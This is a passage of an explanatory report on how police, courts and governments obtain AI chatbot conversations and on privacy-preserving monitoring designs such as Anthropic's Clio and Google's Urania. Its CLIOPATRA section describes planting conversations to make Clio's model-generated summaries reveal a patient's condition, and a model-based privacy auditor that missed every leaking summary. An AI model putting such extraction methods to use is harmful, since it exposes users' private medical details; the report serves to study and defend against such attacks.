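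| Search warrant | Conversations and files | Probable cause, and a precise description of what to seize | A judge, who does not hear from the user | Yes, unless a judge orders silence |
| Emergency request | Whatever the company agrees to give | Danger of death or serious injury, and no time for legal process | The company | Perhaps only afterwards |
| National security letter | Limited information about a user's identity | Relevance to a terrorism or espionage investigation | A senior FBI official | Usually not, because the letter can impose secrecy |
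| Order under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) | Account records or conversations | For surveillance of a person in the US, probable cause that he is a foreign power's agent | A court that sits in secret | Rarely, unless prosecutors use the evidence |
| Police preservation request | Nothing yet, but the company keeps a copy for 90 days, renewable once | No evidence | The police | Only if the company chooses |
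| Civil preservation or discovery order | Records relevant to a lawsuit | Relevance, and a burden in proportion to the case | A judge | Perhaps only from the news, if the user is not a party |
| Foreign request | Account records or conversations | A valid order in the requesting country, or an American one obtained under a treaty | The company in some cases, otherwise courts and officials in both countries | Yes, unless the law forbids it |

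Conversations get more protection than account details. Congress wrote the main statute, the Stored Communications Act, in 1986, long before today's chatbots. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, the Stanford legal scholar Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that the Act still covers conversations with them and requires a warrant for both prompts and replies. She points out that courts have treated traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communication for over 20 years, even though the other party is a computer. They have also treated search queries as the "contents" of such communications.

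The federal government seems to agree that the Act covers chatbots. When an agent applied for the first known warrant for ChatGPT data, he cited the Act, though Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from a template. The FBI also used a warrant to get a suspect's Grok prompts from xAI. But under its policy, xAI asks only for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant". If a court decided that the Act does not cover chatbots, users would have to rely on the Constitution and company policies like xAI's.

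Secret national-security demands are the hardest to assess because the law lets companies publish only ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 for the second half of 2025, compared with 309 ordinary requests in the same period. Anthropic, which publishes its range after a one-year delay, reported between 0 and 99 for 2024.

### Warrants that start from a prompt

Police usually ask a company for the records of a suspect they can name, but *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* (Brewster, Forbes, October 2025) describes a case in which agents had a suspect's prompts and wanted his identity. Homeland Security Investigations was trying to identify the administrator of child abuse sites on the dark web. While chatting with an undercover agent, the administrator mentioned that he used ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts and its answers. The agents then got a warrant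 ordering OpenAI to find the account used for those exchanges. Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025) identifies the case as *U.S. v. Hoehner*, in Maine.

The warrant covered the user's name, address, payment data and other conversations. OpenAI sent a spreadsheet, but its contents are not public. In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, Pfefferkorn (2025) considered the request narrow enough because only one account was likely to contain the same prompt followed by the same long answers. She contrasted it with a warrant for everyone who had searched Google for a particular street address, which might identify guests at a neighbour's party as well as an arsonist.

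*Hoehner* shows that OpenAI can search its records for a prompt and identify the person who wrote it. Police could ask for the identity of everyone who had asked ChatGPT about the route of a particular march. The logs alone would be enough, without retargeting a classifier. OpenAI's policy says a request must "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue", which gives the company a reason to refuse a request this broad, but the policy does not bind courts.

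These requests could spread quickly, judging by Google's experience with geofence warrants, which cover every phone in an area at a given time. After Google began complying with them, they grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply.

In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court considered a geofence warrant that police had used to identify a bank robber. The Court held by 6 to 3 that police had carried out a search when they got his location from Google, even though they asked for only two hours of data, as ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) explains. Google's users had opted in to its location history, but Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing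 the ordinary things cellphone users do", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The ruling in *Chatrie* helps people who want constitutional protection for chats. De Mello Barreto thought the weakest point in their case was that people choose to type their questions, and the Court has now protected data that people chose to share. But *Chatrie* was about location data. It also left lower courts to decide whether the warrant was specific enough and supported by enough evidence, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*. A judge could therefore agree that police need a warrant for chats and still sign one that covers thousands of people.

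### The New York Times case and other civil suits

The largest known demand for AI conversations came from newspapers. In May 2025, during The New York Times' copyright suit, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to stop deleting chats. Days later she refused to narrow the order, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*.

The order covered people with free and paid personal accounts, small teams and ordinary API customers. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu, which large companies and universities use, or API customers with zero data retention. Wang refused to let one ChatGPT user join the case to object.

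OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under a change the two sides had negotiated. Willison (2025) noted in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* that the company still had to keep what it had already saved, along with data from accounts the Times had flagged. In October OpenAI said it was still storing some user data from April to September, which only a small legal and security team could access, so a chat deleted in June may still have been stored in late December.

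The newspapers then asked to read some of the logs. OpenAI offered to search a sample of 20 million conversations itself and hand over only the relevant ones, but Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reported that Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards that satisfied Wang: the sample was a small part of tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a court order limited what the lawyers could do with the chats.

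These are real limits, and the newspapers wanted evidence about ChatGPT, not its users. But removing names hides people's identities less well in conversations than in most records. If OpenAI deleted Tomas's name and email address, his chats would still describe a warehouse, a recent dismissal and a manager, and a colleague could probably work out who wrote them.

A litigant who wants one person's chats will find it harder to get them from OpenAI. The company's rules for civil requests, published in April (OpenAI, 2026), require an order or subpoena that a California court has issued or recognised. OpenAI says it will notify users where it can and may object if lawyers have not first tried to get the data from their opponent. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, it also bars OpenAI from giving a user's conversations to a private litigant on a civil subpoena alone.

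It is usually easier to demand the records from the user. When a teenager sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube over social media addiction, the companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, which included a question about his father's remark that he would get a million-dollar settlement, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). If Tomas sued over his dismissal, the warehouse's lawyers could also ask him for his chats, and a judge could penalise him if he deleted them after he expected a lawsuit.

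### When a company's own search needs no warrant

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so a private company can search its own records without a warrant. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), FedEx employees opened a damaged parcel, found white powder and called federal drug agents. The Supreme Court held that the agents needed no warrant to look at what the employees had already found.

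The same reasoning applies when OpenAI's staff read a flagged conversation and tell the police. In Florida, the company contacted the FBI about a user who had repeatedly described plans to harm a former girlfriend. He later pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, TechSpot reports. The FBI did not need a warrant to accept the information. The Stored Communications Act separately limits what a company may voluntarily give the government, with exceptions for life-threatening emergencies and reports of child abuse.

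Without a warrant, the police may generally look only as far as the company did. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled that an officer needed a warrant to open images that Google had reported after a hash match, because no Google employee had looked at them. Two other appeals courts had reached the opposite conclusion in similar cases. This matters to AI companies because software finds most of what they report. Anthropic says it made 15,079 child-safety reports in the first half of 2026, including 12,614 from hash matching and 2,018 from a classifier for new material. A classifier's judgement is less certain than a hash match, so a court would have more reason to require a warrant if no employee had checked the image. Human review can therefore reduce users' legal protection, because the police may be able to read a chat without a warrant once an employee has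 read it.

A company can also become an agent of the state, in which case the Fourth Amendment applies to its searches. The leading case is *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989). Federal rules required railways to test workers' blood and urine after serious accidents and allowed tests in some other situations. The Supreme Court treated even the optional tests as government searches, because the government had removed the legal obstacles to them and made clear that it wanted the results. Lower courts also ask whether a company had its own reasons to search. AI companies do, because they want to keep fraudsters and abusers off their services, so courts would probably treat most safety monitoring as private searches.

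A legal duty to scan could change that. Suppose Congress, after another massacre, required every chatbot company to check all conversations for threats of violence. The companies would be searching on the government's orders, and any user could argue that the state had searched their chats without suspecting them of anything. Judges might throw out the evidence, strike down the duty, or uphold it. In *Skinner*, the Court found the railway tests reasonable without warrants because they served public safety rather than ordinary law enforcement, and the government would make the same argument for scanning chats to prevent massacres.

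An American user therefore has a stronger constitutional argument against scanning required by law than against the same scanning done voluntarily by a company. This gives officials a reason to informally encourage companies to scan instead of passing a law. If they push too hard, though, a court might apply *Skinner* anyway.

### Heppner's notes to Claude

A warrant satisfies the Fourth Amendment, but it does not override legal privileges such as attorney-client privilege, which protects what clients tell their lawyers. Bradley Heppner, a businessman whom prosecutors accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, claimed that privilege for his conversations with Claude. After learning that he was the target of the investigation, he had used Claude to prepare reports on how he might defend himself, without his lawyers suggesting it. FBI agents found about 31 of these documents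 when they searched his home.

In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled in February that attorney-client privilege did not protect Heppner's conversations with Claude. The judge gave three reasons. First, Claude is not a lawyer. Second, the conversations were not confidential, because under its privacy policy Anthropic collected prompts and answers, trained Claude on them and could disclose them to others, including regulators. Third, Heppner had not gone to Claude for legal advice, which Claude says it cannot give, though Rakoff considered this a closer question. He also ruled that a separate protection for documents prepared for litigation did not apply, because Heppner's lawyers had not asked for them.

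The chats came from copies Heppner had at home, not from Anthropic, so a shorter retention period at Anthropic would have made no difference to him. But Rakoff's second reason applies to anyone who uses a monitored chatbot. When a company reserves the right to read and share conversations, a court may treat this as evidence that the user never expected them to stay private.

Rakoff limited his ruling, writing that the privilege might have applied if lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, because it might then have counted as their agent. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, decided the same day that Rakoff announced his ruling, another federal court protected AI materials that a plaintiff without a lawyer had prepared for her own case. The two results can be reconciled because she was doing a lawyer's work for herself. In civil suits, they also leave people who cannot afford a lawyer with some protection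 that Heppner, who had lawyers, did not get.

### How often governments ask

The number of requests OpenAI receives is rising quickly from a low base, according to its reports for the second halves of 2024 and 2025 and its latest figures. Anthropic received one request in the second half of 2024. When Anthropic updated its transparency page in July 2026, its newest report still covered the second half of 2025.

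| Requests received | OpenAI, July–Dec 2024 | OpenAI, July–Dec 2025 | OpenAI, Jan–June 2026 | Anthropic, July–Dec 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account details | 57 | 224 | 620 | 20 |
| Conversations and files | 13 | 75 | 146 | 2 |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 | 0 |
| Total | 71 | 309 | 794 | 22 |

The number of requests to OpenAI grew elevenfold in 18 months, and user growth explains only part of the increase. ChatGPT had about 300 million weekly users in late 2024 and 800 million a year later, so the rate rose from one request per 4.2 million users to one per 2.6 million. Even if ChatGPT had 1.2 billion users by the first half of 2026, the rate had risen to one per 1.5 million. Pfefferkorn expected something like this, because investigators send more requests once they hear that a company has useful data and will comply.

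In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 requests for conversations, 146 of 224 requests for account details, and one of ten emergency requests. Anthropic received two requests for conversations and provided data for both, but it did so for only seven of the other 20 requests. Neither report shows how many of the remaining requests the company fought and how many failed because it had no data to provide.

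OpenAI handed over conversations from 84 accounts in that half-year, which TechSpot reported as data from more than 80 accounts. It also disclosed account details for 307. Both figures are far smaller than the 20 million conversations in the copyright case. OpenAI made 200 referrals of its own between July and September 2026, more than the number of requests for conversations it had received in the previous six months.

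### Europe and China

OpenAI serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland through an Irish company. Irish police need a judge's authorisation to get data from it, according to OpenAI's policy, and other governments generally have to go through Irish legal process. Since August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has given European police a faster route by allowing authorities in one member state to send an order directly to a service provider in another. The provider normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. An order for the content of messages needs a judge's approval and can cover only fairly serious crimes. The regulation's definition of services that store data for users may well include chatbots, although it was not written with them in mind.

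The EU's Digital Services Act also requires a hosting service to tell the authorities if it comes to suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The Act forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor, so companies do not have to search for such crimes. It is less clear which parts of a chatbot count as a hosting service, though Anthropic says the Act covers "certain features" of its Claude website. The EU's top court has repeatedly ruled against laws that make telecoms companies keep everyone's traffic and location data in case the police want it, but it allows exceptions for serious threats to national security.

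China requires much more. Its Cybersecurity Law makes network operators keep logs for at least six months and give technical help to the police and state security agencies. Under the 2023 rules on generative AI, providers must stop and report any illegal content they discover, including banned political speech. If a provider finds someone using its service for illegal activities, it must restrict the user, keep the records and tell the authorities. Chinese agencies need approval to collect data, but their own superiors can generally grant it instead of an independent judge.

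Heppner could at least claim privilege in open court, and OpenAI could appeal the preservation order. A Chinese company has little chance of defeating a demand from state security. It also cannot delete its logs early to avoid such a demand, because the law requires it to keep them.

### Whether deletion, contracts or a new privilege would help

In the United States, deleting chats quickly protects users well against late demands for their records. If OpenAI has erased a conversation after 30 days, a detective who hears about it in the third month will get nothing from OpenAI. But the police can halt deletion with a preservation request, which needs no judge, and a civil court halted it for millions of people in 2025. Companies may also keep flagged chats longer, up to two years at Anthropic, and these chats belong to the people the police are most likely to take an interest in.

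Zero-retention contracts protected customers' conversations in the copyright case, because OpenAI had no stored copies to preserve. They do not hide who the customer is or how it pays, and many customers keep their own copies. Anthropic tells agencies to request data directly from the business customer where they can, so a zero-retention contract may only change who receives the warrant. American judges can also order companies to help intercept future communications when investigators meet the stricter test for a wiretap. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's report has a separate category for such orders.

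Since 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called for an "AI privilege" that would treat a conversation with a chatbot more like one with a doctor or lawyer. Such a privilege could protect even a stored chat from a valid warrant, which neither of the other measures can do. The law professor Ira Robbins opposes the idea, and Rakoff quotes his argument that recognised privileges depend on "a trusting human relationship" with, for example, a licensed professional who owes the client duties and can be disciplined for breaking them. Supporters could answer that many people ask a chatbot because they cannot afford a professional.

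Safety monitoring makes a legal privilege for AI conversations awkward to draft. Privileges normally require confidentiality, and OpenAI's reviewers can read flagged chats. Legislators could say that safety review does not breach confidentiality, but then a company's contractors might read a confession that the law keeps from a jury. Legislators would also need an exception for people planning crimes, like the one in attorney-client privilege. A broad privilege could also help OpenAI. The Tumbler Ridge families want the shooter's chats so they can show what ChatGPT told her, and the company could cite her privilege to keep them sealed.

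A narrower law might protect only conversations in which people seek legal or medical advice. Judges would have to decide which of each user's messages qualified. The privilege might cover Tomas's questions about unfair dismissal but not his remark about Friday. A court would then see the remark, which sounds like a threat, without the questions that make it look innocent.

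## Whether privacy-preserving monitoring can resist repurposing

There would be less legal dispute if OpenAI had never been able to read Tomas's remark about Friday. Engineers can move towards that by letting a company collect conversations but limiting what its analysis reveals, so that people who read the results learn nothing about Tomas. They can also try to hide the conversations from the company itself. The first approach can still leave conversations open to repurposing, because a company can publish perfectly anonymous statistics and keep every conversation on its servers, where an employee or a government could find another use for it.

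### How Clio turns conversations into statistics

Anthropic's Clio, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights, controls what the analysis reveals. *Clio* describes how it works:

1. A language model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other identifying details. For Tomas, the answer might be "understand the law on unfair dismissal".
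2. Software converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of groups, k. It starts with k points, assigns each embedding to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of its group, and repeats this until the groups settle.
3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
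4. A more capable model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
5. A model acting as a privacy auditor grades each summary from 1 (it could identify an individual) to 5 (it could identify nobody). Clio removes the summaries that fail.

Clio also arranges the groups into broader categories, so an analyst can start with "writing assistance" and work down to people writing dark comedies.

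Anthropic tested Clio's accuracy by generating 19,476 artificial chats on known subjects in 15 languages. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy was 84% on a second artificial set about harmful subjects. Running Clio costs about a twentieth of a cent per conversation.

Anthropic checked 5,000 real conversations for private information and found it in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the model's first answers, and none of the final summaries. These are good results, but a language model did the checking. That checker was right 98% of the time on 1,237 test examples, which Anthropic had written or selected.

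### From a group back to an account

When Anthropic's safety staff see a suspicious group of conversations in their traceable version of Clio, a few authorised reviewers open them. In one case, many accounts had asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same subject. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules by itself, but the reviewers concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. They also removed accounts that all used the same complicated prompt to start sexual role-play, and several that were reselling access to Claude.

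The same method would work against a political group. If 50 members of a strike committee pasted the same template letter into Claude, they would leave much the same pattern as the role-players. Clio could find both groups, and which one had done anything wrong would depend on Anthropic's rules.

Clio can also help people wrongly flagged by other software. Anthropic used it to compare its safety classifiers' flags with a language model's judgement of how worrying each conversation was. The classifiers often flagged people who wanted help with CVs and job applications, perhaps because CVs contain many personal details and the requests looked like attempts to track someone. They also flagged combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters. Tomas needs a new job, so his CV might have triggered a classifier before he mentioned his manager.

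### The CLIOPATRA attack

Clio's privacy depends on language models following their instructions, and people can trick language models. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested whether an outsider could make Clio reveal what one person had said. They built their own copy of Clio rather than attacking Anthropic's live system, and filled it with real chats from a public dataset and 100 invented medical conversations. Acting as the outsider, they planted more conversations and then read the summaries.

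The outsider knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom. A language model given only those facts guessed the condition correctly 22% of the time. By reading the summaries, the outsider could extract the condition in up to 65% of cases, and was almost always right when he gave an answer.

The 65% comes from a copy of Clio that ran on Qwen, a family of Chinese models. On Claude models, for which Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions, the outsider extracted the condition in 17% of cases and was right in all of them. If he guessed in the other cases, he was right in 34% of cases overall, or 39% when a language model helped him read the summaries. These overall figures are the fair comparison with 22%, so the attack was much less effective against the models Clio was intended for than the 65% suggests.

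The attack also worked less well when there were more background chats. Most tests used 1,000. With 100,000, and an outsider who knew five symptoms, it succeeded against 2% of the patients on Claude models. Anthropic could reasonably call that rate low, but the outsider would have learned a medical secret about each of those patients and could be sure it was correct.

In one set of tests, the automated auditor flagged none of the 163 summaries that gave away a patient's condition, and it gave more than half of them its top grade. Its explanations were that the summaries contained no names and that age and gender are common facts. Both points are true, but someone who knows that his neighbour is 47 and has trouble breathing can recognise him from the combination.

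### Anthropic's audit and the reply

Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic before publishing. The company questioned how feasible the attack was but acknowledged that such attacks posed a risk. It told them it was exploring better filters for sensitive details and restrictions on access to Clio.

In August 2026 Anthropic gave more people access to Clio's results. Its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. The researchers received Clio's summaries and counts, which Anthropic also published, but never saw the conversations.

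According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the company hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to break the system. They had two weeks, $1,000 in Claude credits and the summaries Anthropic was about to publish. They could not identify anyone, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project because its summary included some of the software's distinctive wording. Anthropic did not count this as a breach, since many unrelated people use the project, but it plans to require larger groups in future.

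The specialists worked from a threat model, a document in which Anthropic set out the attacks it wanted to guard against. The attacker in it is an outsider who sees only what Anthropic publishes. Anthropic judged that planting conversations was possible but impractical, because the attacker would not know what the researchers were asking, or which weeks they were studying, until the study was over. The planted conversations would also have to be picked in random sampling and get past human reviewers.

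Annamalai and colleagues were not persuaded, because a researcher in the programme, or a friend of one, could know the question and the dates in advance. Anthropic had considered dishonest researchers and planted conversations separately, but not a researcher who plants conversations. They also pointed out that, by Anthropic's own account, malicious users already send Claude enormous numbers of messages. They want audits to assume a stronger attacker than the one who seems most likely today.

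Random sampling is Anthropic's best defence. Suppose users had 100 million conversations in the period and Clio sampled 250,000, or one in 400. An attacker who needed 49 of his own conversations in the sample would have to plant about 20,000. Even then, the conversation he wanted to expose would have a one in 400 chance of being sampled. This makes Clio a poor way to spy on a particular person. Sampling offers less protection if the attacker would settle for any of several thousand people, such as the patients of one clinic.

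The Imperial audit could not settle the dispute because its testers received finished summaries and could not plant anything. Both sides also have some stake in the outcome. Anthropic wants to expand the programme, and Peter Kairouz, who co-wrote CLIOPATRA, works at Google and helped develop Urania, a rival system that CLIOPATRA compares favourably with Clio.

### Leaks that need no attacker

A careless design can expose people without any attack. For *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) generated 3,000 artificial conversations and planted "canaries" (made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other searchable strings) in about 60% of them. Mehta then grouped the conversations and published summaries that quoted examples from each group. Canaries appeared in the summaries of 50 of the 52 groups that contained any.

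Mehta next withheld every group with fewer than 25 conversations and used software to delete anything that looked like an email address, phone number or canary. No canaries leaked, but he could publish only 32 groups instead of 54.

Both results are largely predictable, because summaries that quote people will repeat what they wrote, and software programmed with a canary's format can delete it. CanaryBench is therefore most useful as a simple check for basic mistakes. Clio's summaries aren't supposed to quote anyone, and a pattern that finds phone numbers would not detect a description such as "a warehouse worker who lost his job after an argument about shift changes".

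### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy does not depend on recognising private details. It limits how much any single conversation can affect the published result, whatever the conversation contains. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, use the standard definition. An analysis M is differentially private if

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

for every pair of datasets x and x′ that differ by one conversation, and every set of possible results E. The left side is the probability of getting one of those results from one dataset, and the right side limits it using the probability of getting them from the other. The number ε (epsilon) sets how far apart the two probabilities may be, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases in which that limit fails. When ε is 0.1, adding Tomas's conversation can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely. When ε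 is 1, the limit is about 2.7 times, and when ε is 5 it is about 148 times.

These limits cap how much an attacker can learn. Suppose Tomas's former manager thinks there is a 1% chance that a particular conversation is in the data. After he reads a report with an ε of 1, his estimate should rise to no more than about 2.7%. With an ε of 5, it could rise as high as 60%. (Both figures ignore δ.) The phrase "differentially private" therefore means little unless the company also publishes its ε.

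Analysts get this protection by adding random noise. If 212 people asked about unfair dismissal, the report might give 209 or 214, and nobody could tell whether Tomas was among them.

### How Urania works and what it costs

Clio's designers did not use differential privacy because it relies on noise, which is much harder to add to a sentence than to a number. Liu and colleagues at Google got round this by summarising keywords instead of conversations.

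Like Clio, Urania first summarises conversations and turns the summaries into embeddings. It groups these with a noisy version of k-means, which reveals only the centre of each group. It adds noise to the size of each group and skips groups that then appear too small. A language model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most common keywords. Finally, a language model writes a summary from those keywords alone.

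The guarantee holds even if the models ignore their instructions. A malicious conversation might cause the first model to choose five misleading keywords, but they would have to come from the list, and the noise would limit their influence. In Clio, by contrast, a model that does not follow its instructions can copy a private detail into its answer.

Liu and colleagues compared Urania's topics with those of a simplified Clio that had no formal privacy protection. With no noise at all, the overlap between the two was 0.907 on a scale from 0 to 1. It fell as the privacy protection increased:

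| Setting | Total ε | Topic overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Very low privacy | 17 | 0.723 |
| Low privacy | 14 | 0.461 |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 0.271 |
| High privacy | 5 | 0.078 |

Each total for ε is the sum of the separate allowances for choosing keywords, forming groups, measuring their size and counting words. An ε of 17 permits a result to become about 24 million times as likely, so the formal guarantee at that setting is almost worthless. The real leakage may be far smaller, because the formula describes the worst case. But at the setting with the strongest guarantee, Urania lost nearly all the topics that the simplified Clio had found, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300.

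Urania lost some topics, but a language model chose its remaining summaries over the other system's 62% to 70% of the time. When the model scored the summaries separately, however, both systems averaged less than 1.4 out of 5, so the system Urania outperformed was itself weak. Better methods of private grouping might recover some of the lost topics.

Urania made the CLIOPATRA attack less accurate. Annamalai and colleagues tested the attack on Urania with ε set to 25, a very weak privacy guarantee. On Claude models, the outsider's answers were right 48% of the time, compared with 100% against Clio, because Urania's noise sometimes put the wrong disease in a summary.

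The guarantee also applies to each conversation rather than each person. If Tomas had three conversations, the ε for all of them together would be three times as large. With an ε of 1 for each, the limit would rise from 2.7 times to about 20 times. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day would get very little protection.

Clio can miss a lone bomb-maker, and differential privacy hides him by design because it limits how much any single conversation can affect the result. Urania could show that questions about explosives had doubled in a month, but the company would need another system without Urania's protections to find out who asked them.

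### Who the protection is against

Clio and Urania protect people from those who read the summaries, but offer almost no protection from Anthropic or Google, or from a government that can give those companies orders. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Urania does not deal with the risks of collecting everyone's data in one place. Google could publish differentially private statistics and also give the police the original chats without breaking the mathematical guarantee. Anthropic's threat model likewise leaves out how the company itself uses Clio and how it handles user data in general.

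Clio would also be easy to retarget. Its questions are ordinary sentences, so an analyst could replace "What task is the user working on?" with "What does the user think of the government?" The minimum group size would hide individuals from the analyst, but the operator can switch it off, as Anthropic already does for safety work.

The answers might be wrong as well as intrusive. Anthropic warned its outside researchers that Claude will answer a question about each conversation even if that conversation contains no relevant evidence. In the company's hypothetical example, Claude decides that someone dislikes running because he asked for book recommendations. A ministry that asked about political loyalty could get a judgment of everyone, including people whose conversations never mentioned politics.

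Research can also lead to enforcement. Some of the outside teams' results revealed groups of users who were breaking Anthropic's rules, and Anthropic says it shares such results with its Safeguards team as standard practice. The summaries contain no names, but the team could use them to decide what to look for with the version of Clio that can identify accounts. Few people would object if the subject were fraud, but a user who accepted that academics might study his chats in aggregate might still be surprised that their work could help the company find rule-breakers.

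### Hiding conversations from the company

Engineers can protect users from the company itself by limiting what it can read or keep. The table compares the main designs with Clio and Urania.

| Design | Who can read the conversations | How the company catches misuse | What an order to the company could achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clio or Urania | Authorised staff | It sees trends, and investigates accounts with other tools | Disclosure of stored chats, or analysis with new questions |
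| Zero retention | Nobody afterwards, though software reads them as they arrive | Classifiers check live traffic | New rules for the classifiers, or storage from now on |
| Storage or keys held by the customer | The customer, and the company's software | The customer gets the full alert, and the company gets a summary | New rules for what triggers an alert |
| Trusted execution environment | Nobody but the user, if the hardware and code are sound | A classifier inside blocks replies or sends out a limited alert | New code, which outsiders may be able to notice |
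| Check on the user's device | The user | The device blocks the request or reports a match | A new target list on every device |

Zero retention, customer-held keys and encrypted storage protect old conversations, but they do not stop a company from changing what its software scans for. For example, Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, offers a chatbot called Lumo whose saved chats only the user can unlock, so someone who seized Proton's servers could not read them. But Lumo's model has to process each new message in readable form before it can reply, so the operator of such a service could in principle add a classifier or start keeping copies.

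Fully homomorphic encryption would avoid this by letting a computer process data without decrypting it, but it is still much too slow for a large chatbot. It would also prevent the company from seeing the results of its own safety checks. If the company's classifier flagged a message about nerve gas, the result would be encrypted with the user's key.

### Trusted execution with published code

A trusted execution environment is faster because it decrypts the message, but only inside a protected part of the processor. Before Tomas's phone sends anything, the processor signs a statement identifying the software it is running. The phone checks this against a public list of approved versions. If the software is on the list, the phone encrypts the message so that only that environment can decrypt it. Apple has used this kind of design, called Private Cloud Compute, for some AI requests from iPhones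 since 2024. Apple publishes the software so that outside researchers can inspect it, and iPhones will not send data to a server running any other software.

A developer could put its safety classifier inside the same environment as the chatbot. The classifier would block dangerous answers, and the published code would specify exactly what could leave the environment, for example an account number and the words "biological weapons, severe". To catch someone who tries hundreds of versions of a prompt, the environment would have to store earlier attempts. It could encrypt them with a key that only the approved software can use. Staff could then ban an account without reading its conversations, but they would have less evidence when judging an appeal.

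This gives users some protection from the developer and from a government that commands it. If an official ordered the developer to flag questions about a trade union, the developer would have to release new code, and people who watch the public list would see that something had changed. The official could still force the change, but it would be harder to do secretly.

The protection depends on what the signed statement covers. A classifier like gpt-oss-safeguard reads its monitoring policy each time it runs. If the policy is a separate file that the processor does not check, someone could replace the rule on weapons with a rule on unions without changing the signed statement. To prevent this, the policy would have to be part of the published software.

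A classifier with built-in rules consists of millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them which subjects it will flag. A matching signature proves that Tomas got the same classifier as everyone else, which would stop the company from secretly giving one dissident a stricter version, but it doesn't prove that the classifier doesn't flag political subjects. Outsiders would have to test that with sample questions, and if the company gave them a copy of the classifier, attackers could practise on it too.

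The hardware can also fail. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from protected environments made by Intel and AMD. The attackers needed physical access to the server and equipment costing less than $1,000. An outsider would struggle to get that access, but the company that owns the data centre already has it, and this design is supposed to keep that company out.

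### Apple's photo scanner

A device can also check material before sending it, a method called client-side scanning. In the best-known example, Apple announced in August 2021 that iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse as their owners uploaded them to iCloud, Apple's online storage service.

Apple had designed the system carefully to protect privacy. The phone would turn each photo into a fingerprint and compare it with an encrypted list of fingerprints of known abuse images. It would then attach an encrypted record of the result to the photo, but could not determine whether the photo matched. Apple could not open these records until an account had about 30 matches. Its staff would then look at low-quality copies of the matching photos and, if they showed abuse, report the user to NCMEC. Apple estimated that it would wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion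 each year.

For people with no matching photos, Apple's system for detecting abuse images was more private than the usual practice of scanning pictures on a company's servers, because Apple would learn nothing about their photos from the check. But the mathematics didn't depend on which images were on the list to be matched. If someone replaced the abuse images with photos of Tiananmen Square or a strike poster, the scanner would identify people who had saved those pictures just as accurately, while still keeping photos that didn't match private.

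In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and 12 other security experts argued that only policy would confine such a scanner to abuse images. They also worried that on-device scanning could spread beyond the photos people had chosen to upload. A software update could let the scanner check private notes and drafts that the phone's owner has never shared. Jonathan Mayer and Anunay Kulshrestha of Princeton University, who had built a similar system, warned in The Washington Post in August 2021 that a company could simply swap in a different list.

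Apple had expected this objection. It planned to use only fingerprints supplied by child-protection organisations in at least two countries, so that no single government could add a picture. Its human reviewers would notice if the matches were strike posters, and it promised to refuse any government that asked it to search for other material. These safeguards were useful against a secret addition to the list, but weaker against a government that openly passed a law requiring Apple to search for something else, or against two governments that cooperated to submit the same picture. BT had also said it would resist pressure to extend Cleanfeed, but it lost in court.

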